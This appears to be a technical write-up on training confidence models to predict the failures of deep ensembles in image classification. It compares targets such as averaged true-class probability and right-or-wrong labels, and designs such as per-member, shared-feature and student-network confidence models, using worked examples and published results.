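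Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions and then fitting a single temperature on held-out images. With small training sets, this could halve the average gap between confidence and accuracy compared with an ordinary deep ensemble. The order also matters for a confidence model. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling the members before averaging can change the ensemble's answer, while scaling after averaging never does.

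For example, with *T* = 0.5, scaling ensemble A's average gives about (0.51, 0.47, 0.02), and the answer is still class one. Scaling each member before averaging gives about (0.42, 0.56, 0.01), and the answer changes to class two. A confidence model trained before such a change would have learned to predict a different set of errors.

Scaling after averaging also changes the target. The scaled TCP of ensemble A is 0.51, which is no longer the mean of the members' TCPs, scaled or unscaled. The scaled TCP of ensemble B is 0.46. The two had the same TCP before scaling, so sharpening the average separated the right answer from the wrong one. As *T* approaches 0, the scaled TCP approaches 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one.

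An ensemble's averaged prediction can be calibrated and still be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others with the same MCP. Wu and Gales note that a classifier that assigns every input the overall class frequencies as its probabilities is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot tell one image from another. A confidence model could use the features to detect which images the ensemble is overconfident or underconfident on.

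### A right-or-wrong target

The alternative is to train the confidence model on right-or-wrong labels. Its ideal output is the probability that the ensemble's answer is correct, whether the loss is squared error or binary cross-entropy. Granese and colleagues show that the best possible rejection rule rejects a prediction when its true probability of error exceeds a threshold. A confidence model that learned the probability of correctness perfectly would therefore give the best possible ranking of predictions.

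Averaged TCP mixes the chance of being right with the ensemble's own confidence. With two classes, if the ensemble's MCP is *m* and its chance of being right is *r*, the ideal outputs are:

- *rm* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*) for averaged TCP
- *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *m*)/*m* for the ratio
- *r* for right-or-wrong labels

| | Ensemble's MCP | Chance of being right | Ideal output, averaged TCP | Ideal output, ratio | Ideal output, right-or-wrong |
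|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.80 |
| Image 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.680 | 0.971 | 0.95 |
| Image 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.502 | 0.984 | 0.60 |

The ensemble is four times as likely to be wrong on image 1 as on image 2, yet averaged TCP and MCP both rank image 1 higher. A confidence model that learned averaged TCP perfectly would correct this ranking only if the ensemble's chance of being right on image 1 fell below about 68%.

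An underconfident ensemble produces cases like Image 2. The members disagree enough to keep the average at 0.70, but the ensemble's answer is nearly always right. Averaged TCP can never rank such an image highly because its ideal output cannot exceed the ensemble's MCP.

The ratio ranks images 1 and 2 in the right order but misplaces image 3. When the average is split almost evenly between two classes, the ratio is close to 1 whichever of them is correct. Image 3 therefore gets the highest score, although it is the riskiest of the three.

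With two classes, the correct ranking is still recoverable from a model trained on averaged TCP. If its output is *c*, the chance of being right is

*r* = (*c* − (1 − *m*)) / (2*m* − 1)

For image 1, *r* is (0.794 − 0.01)/0.98, or 0.80. When the ensemble is nearly undecided, small errors in *c* cause large errors in *r*. For image 3, an error of 0.01 in *c* would change *r* by 0.5. With more than two classes, *r* cannot be calculated from *c* and *m* alone, because *c* also depends on how the ensemble divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

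### Why single-network results are a weak guide

Corbière and colleagues nevertheless found that TCP did slightly better than right-or-wrong labels in experiments on single networks. They compare the extra detail in TCP to that in knowledge distillation, where a small network learns from a larger one's probabilities instead of plain labels.

With two classes, that extra detail is only the classifier's own confidence, because TCP equals the MCP, *m*, for a right answer and 1 − *m* for a wrong one. With more classes, TCP also distinguishes an error in which the correct class had a probability of 0.45 from one in which it had 0.01.

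TCP also changes how much each image matters in training. The targets for a right and a wrong answer differ by 2*m* − 1, which is 0.98 when MCP is 0.99 but only 0.02 when MCP is 0.51. With right-or-wrong labels, the difference is always 1. Squared error depends on the square of the difference, so under TCP, telling right from wrong counts about 2,400 times as much at an MCP of 0.99 as at 0.51. This may help, because confident errors are the ones that MCP ranks worst, but it provides little training signal for separating right from wrong among low-confidence predictions.

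An overconfident single network makes few low-confidence predictions, so the two targets are nearly the same, which may be why the results differed by only a point or two. The choice of target should matter more for an ensemble whose members often disagree, because it makes more low-confidence predictions.

The single-network comparison also changed the loss along with the target, pairing TCP with squared error and right-or-wrong labels with binary cross-entropy and its variants. Corbière and colleagues mention squared error with targets of 0 and 1 as another option, but their table gives no result for it. TCP's small advantage could therefore come partly from the loss.

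Right-or-wrong labels have the better ideal output, but a confidence model can approach it only with enough errors to learn from. Granese and colleagues argue that the true chance of error cannot in general be learned from training examples, and that a good classifier makes too few errors to train a reliable detector. An ensemble usually makes even fewer errors than its members. Averaged TCP may therefore be the better choice in practice despite its flawed ideal output, if a confidence model can learn it.

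## Why networks with different random starts are hard to regress on

Corbière says his confidence model had difficulty converging on the averaged TCP because each ensemble member behaves differently and the weights of one arbitrary member are not a reliable starting point. He reports no architecture, dataset or numbers, so it is unclear whether the training loss stayed high or the model only did badly on new images.

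The two reasons are separate problems. If the members behave differently, one member's features may not contain enough information to predict the other members' probabilities. If no member's weights are a good starting point, training may fail to use the information even when it is there. Better training would help only with the second problem.

### What one member's features leave open

In a single network, the features that ConfidNet receives fix every class probability, so only the label is unknown.

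Each member of an ensemble computes its own features from an image, so two images of the same class could have identical features in member 1 but get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for the correct class from member 2. A confidence model that receives only member 1's features has to give both images the same score.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for an invented ensemble of five members. Given member 1's features and the label, member 1's own TCP is known exactly. Suppose that each of the other four TCPs still has a variance of 0.04, a standard deviation of 0.2, and that each pair of them has a correlation of 0.5. The covariance of each pair is then 0.02. The variance of the average adds up four variances and twelve covariances (each of the six pairs counts twice) and divides by five squared:

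(4 × 0.04 + 12 × 0.02) / 25 = 0.016

The standard deviation is about 0.13. Training on member 1's features cannot bring the mean squared error below 0.016, even if the confidence model also receives the label. The unexplained variance would be 0.0064 if the correlation were 0 and 0.0256 if it were 1.

The problem should be smaller on training images. A probability can't vary much if it is nearly always close to 1, and a variance of 0.04 is impossible once a member's average TCP exceeds about 0.96.

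The limit also applies only while the encoder is frozen. ConfidNet's second phase trains a copy of member 1's encoder, which takes the image as input. The image determines every member's probabilities, so no information is missing, but the copy has to learn to compute what the four other encoders compute.

### Reordered units

Two ensemble members can compute the same function with very different weights. Each layer consists of units that each compute one number. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) explains that swapping two units in a hidden layer leaves the network's output unchanged if their incoming and outgoing weights move with them.

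For example, suppose a network has the features (3, 1) for an image, and its head computes a raw score as twice the first feature minus the second, which gives 5. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so its features are (1, 3), its head weights are −1 and 2, and its score is also 5. But applying the first network's head to the second network's features gives −1. Averaging the two networks' weights doesn't work either. In the simplest case, the averaged network has features (2, 2) and head weights 0.5 and 0.5, so its score is 2 instead of 5.

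Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 ways to order the units in a simple network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^35160 for VGG-16, the design that Corbière and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two training runs therefore have practically no chance of ending with their units in the same order.

This is why simply averaging the members' encoders would not give the confidence model a neutral starting point. However, member 1's features lack information about member 2's probabilities only if the two members compute different functions. If member 2 were only a reordered copy of member 1, member 1's features would also determine member 2's probabilities, and the confidence model's new layers could learn to use the features in any order.

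### Whether separate runs learn the same function

Networks trained from different random starts compute different functions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained three convolutional networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, each from several random starts. The weights from any two starts were almost orthogonal. Reordering the hidden units could produce that result without changing the predictions, but the predictions differed too. Networks from separate runs disagreed on the class much more often than snapshots from a single run, which mostly agreed.

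Fort and colleagues also measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which grows as the members' probability vectors move away from their average. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on SVHN's house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the divergence was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for snapshots from one run. This gap was smaller on more familiar images. When they varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately, the starting weights had the larger effect.

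The members still have a good deal in common. By Fort and colleagues' formula, two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on about 19% of images if their errors were independent. They found that separately trained networks disagreed less than the formula predicts for independent errors, so the networks shared more errors than chance would produce.

The features of separately trained networks are also only partly alike. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starts, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They matched each unit in one network to the unit in the same layer of another network whose output correlated with it most strongly. They then predicted each unit's output from a weighted sum of the outputs of all units in the other network's layer, fitting the weights with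 and without a penalty that pushes them towards zero.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 | Mapping error, no penalty | Mapping error, mild penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.439 |

In the first layer, a few units in one network were enough to predict a unit in the other. In the last three layers, the mappings predicted poorly. The heaviest penalty, which probably suppresses nearly all the weights, gave errors between 0.48 and 0.52, so the unpenalised mapping for layer five had learned almost nothing.

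Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned unique features or training had failed to find a good mapping. Their results suggest that training was at least partly to blame. A mapping trained without a penalty can match any mapping trained with one, yet it had the higher error in every layer. Unless it had overfitted, training had not found the best solution. The same ambiguity applies to Corbière's failed attempt, and Li and colleagues faced it even in linear regression, a much simpler problem.

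*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compared layers closer to the one ConfidNet uses, in ten networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10 from different starts. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar each pair of images is in one layer's features with how similar the same pair is in another's, regardless of the order of the units. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time when measured by CKA, but only 45.4% of the time when measured by linear regression. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) found the same consistent relationship between layers in five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using both CKA and a corrected version of it.

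A high hit rate means only that the corresponding layer is more similar than the other layers. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the last layer before the class scores, which had 64 units, two networks shared only about ten directions, as many as there are classes. Those were mostly the directions in which the features varied most. Member 1's features therefore probably contain what the members share about an image's class, but not all the smaller differences that decide a borderline case. Wider networks had more similar features, so less information may be lost for them.

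### Aligning members to create a starting point

Ainsworth and colleagues tried to undo the reordering. They searched for the order of one network's units that best matched another's, then moved in a straight line from one set of weights to the other. The loss barrier is the highest loss along the line minus the average loss of the two networks. The barrier fell to zero for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, but not for ResNets of ordinary width. It fell by 67% on ImageNet.

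Two members can make different predictions even when the loss barrier between them is zero. Fort and colleagues traced curved paths of low loss between separately trained CIFAR-10 networks and found that the predictions changed along these paths while accuracy hardly did. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100, and the merged network did not perform as well as an ensemble of the two. Alignment cannot recover information that one member lacks, but the average of several aligned encoders could be a more neutral starting point than any single member.

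Merging more than two networks is harder. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that Ainsworth and colleagues' method for several networks aligns each one with the average of the others, which may be a poor network. The paper proposes merging networks in pairs and then merging the results, so eight networks take three rounds. An encoder merged this way might suit a confidence model, but low classification loss doesn't prove that it would.

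### What distillation suggests about training

Learning the averaged TCP resembles knowledge distillation, with the ensemble as the teacher and the confidence model as the student. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that students often remain surprisingly far from their teachers' probabilities, even when the students are large enough to match them perfectly. It identifies optimization difficulties as a key reason. A student receives the same images as its teacher, so training can fail even when no information is missing.

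*Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) varied how far a student's starting weights were from its teacher's, using ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Training reduced the loss less efficiently for students that started far away. This is relevant to the choice of starting weights for a confidence model, because a model copied from member 1 starts close to one of the five networks it has to learn from and far from the other four. The comparison is loose because the teachers in this experiment were untrained networks with random weights.

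Averaging should also make the target easier to predict in one respect, because some of the members' individual deviations cancel out. In the five-member illustration, a model with member 1's features leaves a variance of 0.04 unexplained when it predicts the TCP of one other member. The unexplained variance falls to 0.025 when the target is the average of the other four members. It falls further, to 0.016, when the target is the average of all five, because member 1's contribution to that average is known.

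The average is also less extreme than its members' predictions, which may help training. *Knowledge Distillation via Route Constrained Optimization* (2019) trained small students on CIFAR-100 to imitate a ResNet-50 saved after 10, 40, 120 and 240 epochs. Students found the teacher harder to imitate the longer it had been trained. An early teacher is less certain, like an ensemble's average, but it may also be easier to imitate because it has learned a simpler function, so this is only indirect evidence that averages are easier to learn.

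A confidence model also doesn't need to start from the network whose failures it predicts, as Luo and colleagues showed in experiments with a ViT and a ResNet-50. Work from 2026, discussed later, found that one model's features partly predict its disagreement with others. A single member's features are therefore unlikely to be useless for predicting the average, but relying on them could still lose enough information to cancel ConfidNet's small advantage over MCP.

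### Members that share a pretrained network

Both of Corbière's reasons are weaker if the members start from the same pretrained network. In the extreme case, every member keeps the pretrained encoder frozen and trains only its own head. The same features then determine all the members' probabilities, and only the label remains unknown, as with a single network.

If the members fine-tune the encoder, their features drift apart, though probably less than after separate random starts. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes the members of a standard deep ensemble as reliably ending in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. It contrasts this with a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues that runs that share their early training and then see the examples in different orders end up linearly connected. This means that the loss stays low on the straight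 line between their weights.

Averaging the weights of such networks can therefore produce a good network without aligning them first. Ainsworth and colleagues cite Wortsman and colleagues, who reached state-of-the-art accuracy on ImageNet in 2022 by averaging the weights of many fine-tuned models. They also cite Juneja and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned networks are not always linearly connected. For an ensemble of fine-tuned members, the confidence model could start from the averaged encoder or from the pretrained network.

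The drawback of a shared start is that members may disagree less. Fort and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks from separate random starts with networks taken at intervals from a single long run whose learning rate repeatedly rose and fell. The separate starts produced significantly more varied predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues attribute this difference to the other networks' shared start. An ensemble that is easier to regress on may therefore gain less from averaging.

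### How to separate missing information from poor optimization

A first test looks for pairs of held-out images that have the same label and nearly identical features in member 1. The images are held out because TCPs on training images are mostly close to 1. Half the mean squared difference between the averaged TCPs of each pair estimates the variance that member 1's features leave unexplained. In the five-member illustration, this estimate would be about 0.016. Poor optimization can't inflate it, because the test doesn't train a confidence model.

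The pairs never match exactly, especially with many features, so the mismatch could cause some of the difference. Repeating the calculation with member 1's own TCP shows how much. That difference would be zero if the features and labels were identical, so a large value means the pairs are too far apart for the test to work.

A second test trains three confidence models on frozen features and gives each one the correct label as an extra input. This would be impossible in actual use, but it removes the uncertainty about the label.

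| Features the model receives | Target | Lowest possible squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1's | Member 1's TCP | 0 |
| Member 1's | Averaged TCP | Variance left unexplained |
| All members' | Averaged TCP | 0 |

For the first and third models, the members' heads already provide a perfect solution, since they turn the features into probabilities. If either model still has a substantial error on its training images, it may be poorly optimized or too small. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) cites experiments in which distillation failed because the student had too little capacity for its teacher. Building the members' heads into the confidence model rules out a lack of capacity, since the model can then represent the perfect solution. If it reaches zero error when it starts from the members' head weights but not from random ones, poor optimization is the cause.

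The second model is closest to Corbière's situation. If the first and third models succeed and the second model's error levels off near the variance estimated from the pairs, member 1's features lack the necessary information. If it stays well above that estimate, training has failed to use information that the features contain.

The last step is to unfreeze the encoder so that the confidence model can learn from the image. Comparing training runs that start from member 1, from random weights and from a merged encoder would test Corbière's second reason. If the training error stays high from every start and a larger model does no better, optimization is the likely cause. If the training error falls but the error on new images does not, the model has converged and needs more or better examples. If the model instead lacks information, one remedy is to give it the features of every member.

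## One confidence model for the whole ensemble

A single confidence model for an ensemble can take as input the features of every member, the features of one member, or only the members' probabilities. It can also work from the image, using either a new encoder or a single student network trained to imitate the ensemble's average prediction. The table compares these designs for five members on CIFAR-10, with 512 features from each encoder. The last column counts the encoders each design adds to the five that the ensemble already runs on each image.

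| Design | Input | What the input lacks | Extra encoders per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's encoder | 512 features | What the other four members compute | 0, or 1 if a copy is fine-tuned |
| Every member's features | 2,560 features | Details that all five encoders discard | 0, or 5 if copies are fine-tuned |
| Every member's probabilities | 50 probabilities | Everything else about the image | 0 |
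| New encoder | The image | The members' outputs | 1 |
| Student | The image | Disagreement between the members | 1, or the student replaces all five |

The first design is the weakest in theory, because one member's features only partly determine the other members' probabilities. Corbière's unsuccessful attempt appears to be the only direct test of a confidence model on a deep ensemble's average. There may be others, since papers also call these models meta-models, error predictors or risk networks. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021), for example, uses error predictors, but it averages an ensemble of them to judge one classifier. The evidence for the other four designs comes from related experiments.

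### Every member's features

Concatenating the five members' features gives the confidence model the same inputs that the members' heads use to compute their probabilities. Only the true label is then unknown, as with ConfidNet on a single network. The confidence model could contain frozen copies of the five heads, which would let it compute the averaged prediction exactly and use its trainable layers only to learn where that prediction is wrong.

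The extra computation is small. With 400 units, as in one of Corbière's ConfidNet experiments, the first layer needs about one million weights for 2,560 features, compared with 0.2 million for 512. Overfitting is the greater risk, because the confidence model has five times as many inputs but no more training images, and the ensemble makes few errors for it to learn from.

Frozen features may also not be enough. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet improved on MCP's AUPR-Error only after its copy of the encoder was fine-tuned. Doing the same for a five-member ensemble would require five more encoders, which would double the computation for each image.

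The closest tested method combines features from several layers of one network. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2023) froze a trained classifier and attached a small set of layers at each of several depths. Each set reduces the features at its depth to a shorter list, and a final layer combines the lists. The output is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is and can be concentrated around one prediction or spread over many.

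The table gives AUROC followed by AUPR-Error, both in percent. Whitebox is an earlier confidence model that also uses several layers but learns only whether the classifier is right. LULA adds units to a trained network and trains them partly on images from outside the dataset.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's MCP | 96.7 / 39.4 | 92.1 / 46.6 | 86.8 / 65.7 |
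| Dirichlet meta-model's MCP | 97.4 / 44.5 | 92.2 / 54.2 | 85.8 / 68.2 |
| Whitebox | 94.9 / 30.4 | 90.2 / 45.7 | 80.3 / 52.5 |
| LULA | 98.8 / 40.7 | 94.5 / 47.3 | 87.5 / 66.0 |

The meta-model has the best AUPR-Error on all three datasets, but its AUROC is barely above the classifier's on CIFAR-10 and below it on CIFAR-100. Shen and colleagues scored the meta-model on its own predictions rather than the classifier's, so its errors may differ from the classifier's or be more numerous, and a higher error rate alone can raise AUPR-Error. Whitebox did worse than MCP everywhere, so access to more layers does not guarantee a better ranking.

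Shen and colleagues measured the benefit of joining layers only for detecting unfamiliar images. When a CIFAR-10 classifier received house numbers from SVHN, the full meta-model distinguished the two datasets with an AUROC of 100.0%, against 90.6% for a linear version attached to the last layer alone. Early layers probably help with this task because they respond to colours and textures that are unusual for the training set. Other members' final features would instead help because they determine those members' probabilities, so this result provides little evidence about joining features across an ensemble.

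### Why the order of the members matters

An ordinary network layer has a separate weight for each position in its input. Suppose two members give the predicted class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the layer weights the first position by 0.8 and the second by 0.2. The result is 0.80. If the members swap places, the result becomes 0.50, although the ensemble's prediction is the same. The members must therefore appear in the order used in training.

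Keeping the order fixed is easy, and it lets the confidence model learn that one member is more reliable than another. But replacing or dropping a member would then require retraining the confidence model.

The alternative is pooling, which processes each member in the same way and then averages the results:

*c* = *f*( (1/*M*) Σₘ *g*(*pₘ*) )

Here *pₘ* is member *m*'s probability vector, and *g* and *f* are small trainable networks. The order of the members no longer matters, and their number can change. But *g* has to do more than pass its input through, or the pooled result is just the averaged prediction. For example, if *g* also outputs squares, the confidence model can detect disagreement that averaging removes. Two members with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as two with 0.5 each, but their mean square is 0.41 instead of 0.25.

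Pooling works for probabilities because each entry in the vector refers to the same class for every member, but a given hidden feature has no shared meaning across networks with different random starts. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, faced this problem when they trained a risk network to find errors in outlines of skin and breast lesions. Its training examples came from five separately trained networks, but in use it had to find errors in the outlines of a sixth. They therefore excluded the networks' hidden features and used the image, the predicted probabilities, the predicted outline and the distance to that outline.

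Averaging features is more reasonable when the encoders share a starting point. *Classification of Radio Sources Through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) built an ensemble by fine-tuning one encoder 50 times, each time with a new random head, and averaged the members' features. If the members had separate random starts, each would first need its own trainable layer to map its features to a common form. The confidence model would then again depend on identifying which member produced which features.

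### Only the members' probabilities

The 50 probabilities are enough to compute the ensemble's MCP, its entropy and every measure of disagreement between the members' predictions. A confidence model that takes them as input adds almost no computation to running the ensemble. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the input grows to 5,000 numbers, and pooling becomes more useful because it reuses the same weights for every member.

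A single confidence model for the whole ensemble can improve on MCP when the ensemble's probabilities are systematically wrong. Suppose the ensemble is right 55% of the time when it gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.4, but 80% of the time when it gives ship 0.6 and aeroplane 0.4. MCP is 0.6 for both groups, but a model trained on labelled examples can learn to rank the second group higher. It could also learn that the ensemble is usually right when one particular member disagrees with the rest.

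The confidence model cannot distinguish between two images that produce the same 50 numbers, even if one is sharp and the other badly blurred. Adding the image as an input, as Paul and colleagues did, removes this limit but requires another encoder.

### A new encoder

An encoder trained from scratch avoids favouring any one member, but it has to learn all its features from the confidence target. That target, the averaged TCP, is a single number per image and is nearly always close to 1 on training images. A classifier learns its features from class labels, which carry much more information about what each image contains, so starting from a pretrained encoder is likely to work better.

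Totakura and Chakraborty (2026), in *MetaErr*, tested a model that receives only the image. They deliberately trained a GoogLeNet classifier to a low accuracy, then used held-out images to train a ResNet-50 to predict whether the classifier would be right. They report that when the system accepted 70% of the CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy was 90.9% with MCP, 91.5% with MetaErr and 92.5% with the two combined.

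The accuracy reported for the combination is impossible. The classifier was right on 64.1% of the test images, so accuracy on any 70% of them cannot exceed 64.1/70, or 91.5%. Even the accuracy reported for MetaErr alone would require it to rank the images almost perfectly. On CIFAR-100, the ceiling at 30% coverage is 77.2%. MetaErr reaches that ceiling, and the combination also exceeds it, by about one point. The most likely explanation is an error in the evaluation, so these results do not support the design.

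Totakura and Chakraborty point out the practical advantage that the confidence model can run before the classifier. With a five-member ensemble and encoders of equal size, rejecting 30% of images in advance would reduce the average from 5 encoder runs per image to 1 + 0.7 × 5, or 4.5. But a confidence model used this way cannot use the ensemble's probabilities, which are probably its most informative input.

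### A student network

A student learns to reproduce the whole averaged prediction. If *s*(*k*) is the probability that the student gives to class *k*, a usual training loss for one image is

loss = −Σₖ *p̄*(*k*) log *s*(*k*)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the ensemble's. The ensemble's probabilities give the student more information than the averaged TCP alone. Ensembles A and B from earlier had the same averaged TCP, although only A was right. Their averaged predictions differ, so a student gets different targets for them and can learn which class each ensemble predicts.

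A confidence head on the student would start from features that summarise the ensemble's average prediction, which no single member's encoder provides. This would address Corbière's objection to starting from one arbitrary member. The student would still be hard to train well, because Stanton and colleagues found that students' probabilities often remain far from their teachers'. It also learns nothing about disagreement among members that the average hides.

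The confidence head predicts the failures of whichever model its training target comes from. If it is trained on the student's TCP, or on whether the student is correct, it predicts the student's failures. That is appropriate if the student replaces the ensemble, and the method is then ordinary ConfidNet on a single network. If the ensemble still gives the answers, the head must be trained on the averaged TCP or on whether the ensemble is correct.

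Confusing the two can hurt failure prediction even when the student imitates the ensemble well. Suppose the ensemble is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images and the student on 60, with 35 errors in common. A head that identified the student's errors perfectly would miss 15 of the ensemble's errors and flag 25 of its correct answers. Its yes-or-no output would predict the ensemble's failures with an AUROC of only 0.84.

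Replacing the ensemble with a student reduces the number of encoders from five to one, or to two if the confidence head has its own fine-tuned copy. If the ensemble stays in use, the student is a sixth encoder that only supplies features for the confidence head.

### Comparing learned scores with the ensemble's own

All these designs must outperform scores that the ensemble provides without further training. The simplest are its MCP and the entropy of its averaged prediction. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed that the ensemble's MCP is useful even when some images belong to no known class. They trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a mixture of digits and letters. Monte Carlo dropout often gave wrong answers with high confidence, while deep ensembles were significantly more robust.

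A confidence model with its own encoder takes about as much compute to run as another ensemble member, so a fair comparison gives an extra member to the ensemble without the confidence model. Corbière did this for the smallest case, comparing ConfidNet on one network with the MCP of two averaged networks. The table gives AUPR-Error followed by AUROC, in percent.

| Dataset | One network, MCP | Two networks, MCP | One network, ConfidNet |
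|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.3 / 97.2 | 43.7 / 97.3 | 60.2 / 97.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 37.9 / 98.5 | 43.2 / 98.7 | 47.8 / 98.8 |
| SVHN | 46.2 / 92.9 | 46.4 / 93.0 | 48.7 / 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.9 / 91.5 | 48.8 / 92.3 | 54.0 / 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4 / 85.8 | 70.5 / 86.4 | 73.3 / 87.0 |

ConfidNet leads throughout, but its AUROC lead over two networks on CIFAR-10 is only 0.1 points. The two systems also make different errors, and the comparison leaves out accuracy, the main thing a second network improves. For larger ensembles, adding a member is a weaker alternative to a confidence model. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that the original deep ensemble experiments gained little beyond ten members.

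*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a deep ensemble with two kinds of learned confidence head on single networks. One predicts the network's cross-entropy loss, and the other whether the network is right. Both use the features from the last layer before the class scores and, unlike ConfidNet, train together with the classifier. The table shows how they ranked among 18 methods on ImageNet. The second measure is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of images rejected, so it also rises with the classifier's accuracy.

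| Method | Rank by AUROC | Rank by area under accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 3 | 1 |
| Plain network | 10 | 6 |
| Right-or-wrong head | 15 | 12 |
| Loss head | 17 | 14 |

These ranks exaggerate the differences, because most methods had an AUROC within 1.4 points of the plain network's. On CIFAR-10, most were within two points, and the best reached about 95%. The order of the methods also changed considerably between the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for AUROC.

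Several features of the benchmark favour the ensemble. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways to turn an ensemble's predictions into a score and reported the best, while each head had only one output. Each head also predicted a single network's errors, not the ensemble's. On ImageNet, all the networks started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, so the result may not hold for members trained from separate random initialisations. The benchmark shows that an ensemble can outperform a single network with a learned head, but it did not test whether a learned head could improve the ensemble.

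The heads ran much faster than the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, a batch of images took 0.063 seconds with the right-or-wrong head, about the same as without it, and 0.343 seconds with the ensemble.

Agreement between members can also be a strong baseline. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that, on three-dimensional scans, the average overlap between pairs of members' outlines consistently detected failures better than the other methods tested.

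### Ten evidential networks

Corbière also experimented with a real ensemble in his thesis, but did not test a learned score on it. He trained ten evidential networks on CIFAR-10. An evidential network outputs a positive number for each class, called a concentration parameter, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution. Dividing each number by their sum gives the class probabilities, and the sum measures how much evidence the network has for its prediction.

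He averaged the members' concentration parameters instead of their probabilities, which gives more weight to members with more evidence. For example, with two classes, members with parameters (9, 1) and (1, 1) assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the first class. Averaging these probabilities gives 0.70, but averaging the parameters gives (5, 1), or a probability of 0.83.

From the averaged parameters, Corbière computed MCP, entropy, two measures of evidence and his own score, KLoS. KLoS measures how far the predicted Dirichlet distribution is from a reference distribution concentrated on the predicted class, so a low value means high confidence. With ensembling, all five scores detected both errors and unfamiliar images better. KLoS did best, with an AUROC of 93.8% for errors on CIFAR-10 and 88.7% for unfamiliar images from TinyImageNet. The largest gains were for unfamiliar images, where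 the AUROC of the two evidence measures rose by about eight points.

Like MCP, KLoS can be computed without the correct label. Corbière also defined a version that uses the correct class instead of the predicted one, as TCP does, and trained a confidence model called KLoSNet to estimate it. On single networks, KLoSNet detected errors better than KLoS on every benchmark, but Corbière gives no KLoSNet result for the ten-network ensemble. Training KLoSNet on the averaged concentration parameters and comparing its result with the 93.8% from KLoS would test whether learned confidence still helps after ensembling.

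## One confidence model for each member

Corbière also suggested attaching a confidence model to each ensemble member, training these models separately and averaging their outputs, but he did not test this.

The idea avoids both problems he blamed for his failed first attempt. The first confidence model receives member 1's features, which determine all of member 1's probabilities, so only the label is unknown. Any fine-tuning of the copied encoder starts from the weights of the network being evaluated. Each training run is an ordinary ConfidNet run on a single network.

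### When the average is exact

The ensemble's TCP is the mean of its members' TCPs, so perfect estimates of the members' TCPs would average to the ensemble's TCP. Estimation errors average the same way. If five estimates are off by +0.10, +0.05, 0, −0.05 and −0.02, their mean is off by +0.016.

Right-or-wrong estimates do not average like this. Even if they were perfect, their average would be the share of members that are right. For ensemble A from earlier, that share is 1/3, although the ensemble is right. An ensemble can also be wrong when most of its members are right. Suppose two members give cat a probability of 0.51 and a third gives dog a probability of 1. The averaged prediction is dog, at 0.66. If the image shows a cat, perfect estimates average 2/3 because two of the three members are right, but the ensemble is wrong.

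### What each model cannot see

A confidence model has no label for a new image, so its best possible TCP estimate is an average over the labels that are still possible given its member's features. The other members' features also contain evidence about the label, but a separately trained confidence model never receives it.

Take three members that classify images as cat or dog. On the images in question, each gives its preferred class a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. If a member's features reveal nothing more, its confidence model should output

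0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The three confidence models' outputs average 0.82 whether all three members choose dog or two choose dog and one chooses cat. In the second case, the averaged prediction gives dog only 0.63, so the ensemble's TCP is 0.63 or 0.37, depending on the label, and an estimate of 0.82 is too high either way. The ensemble's own MCP distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.90 in the first and 0.63 in the second.

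Each of these confidence models is correct on average for its own member, but their mean does not reflect disagreement between members. This problem should be milder in practice, because a member's features can indicate that an image is ambiguous, and members probably disagree more often on ambiguous images.

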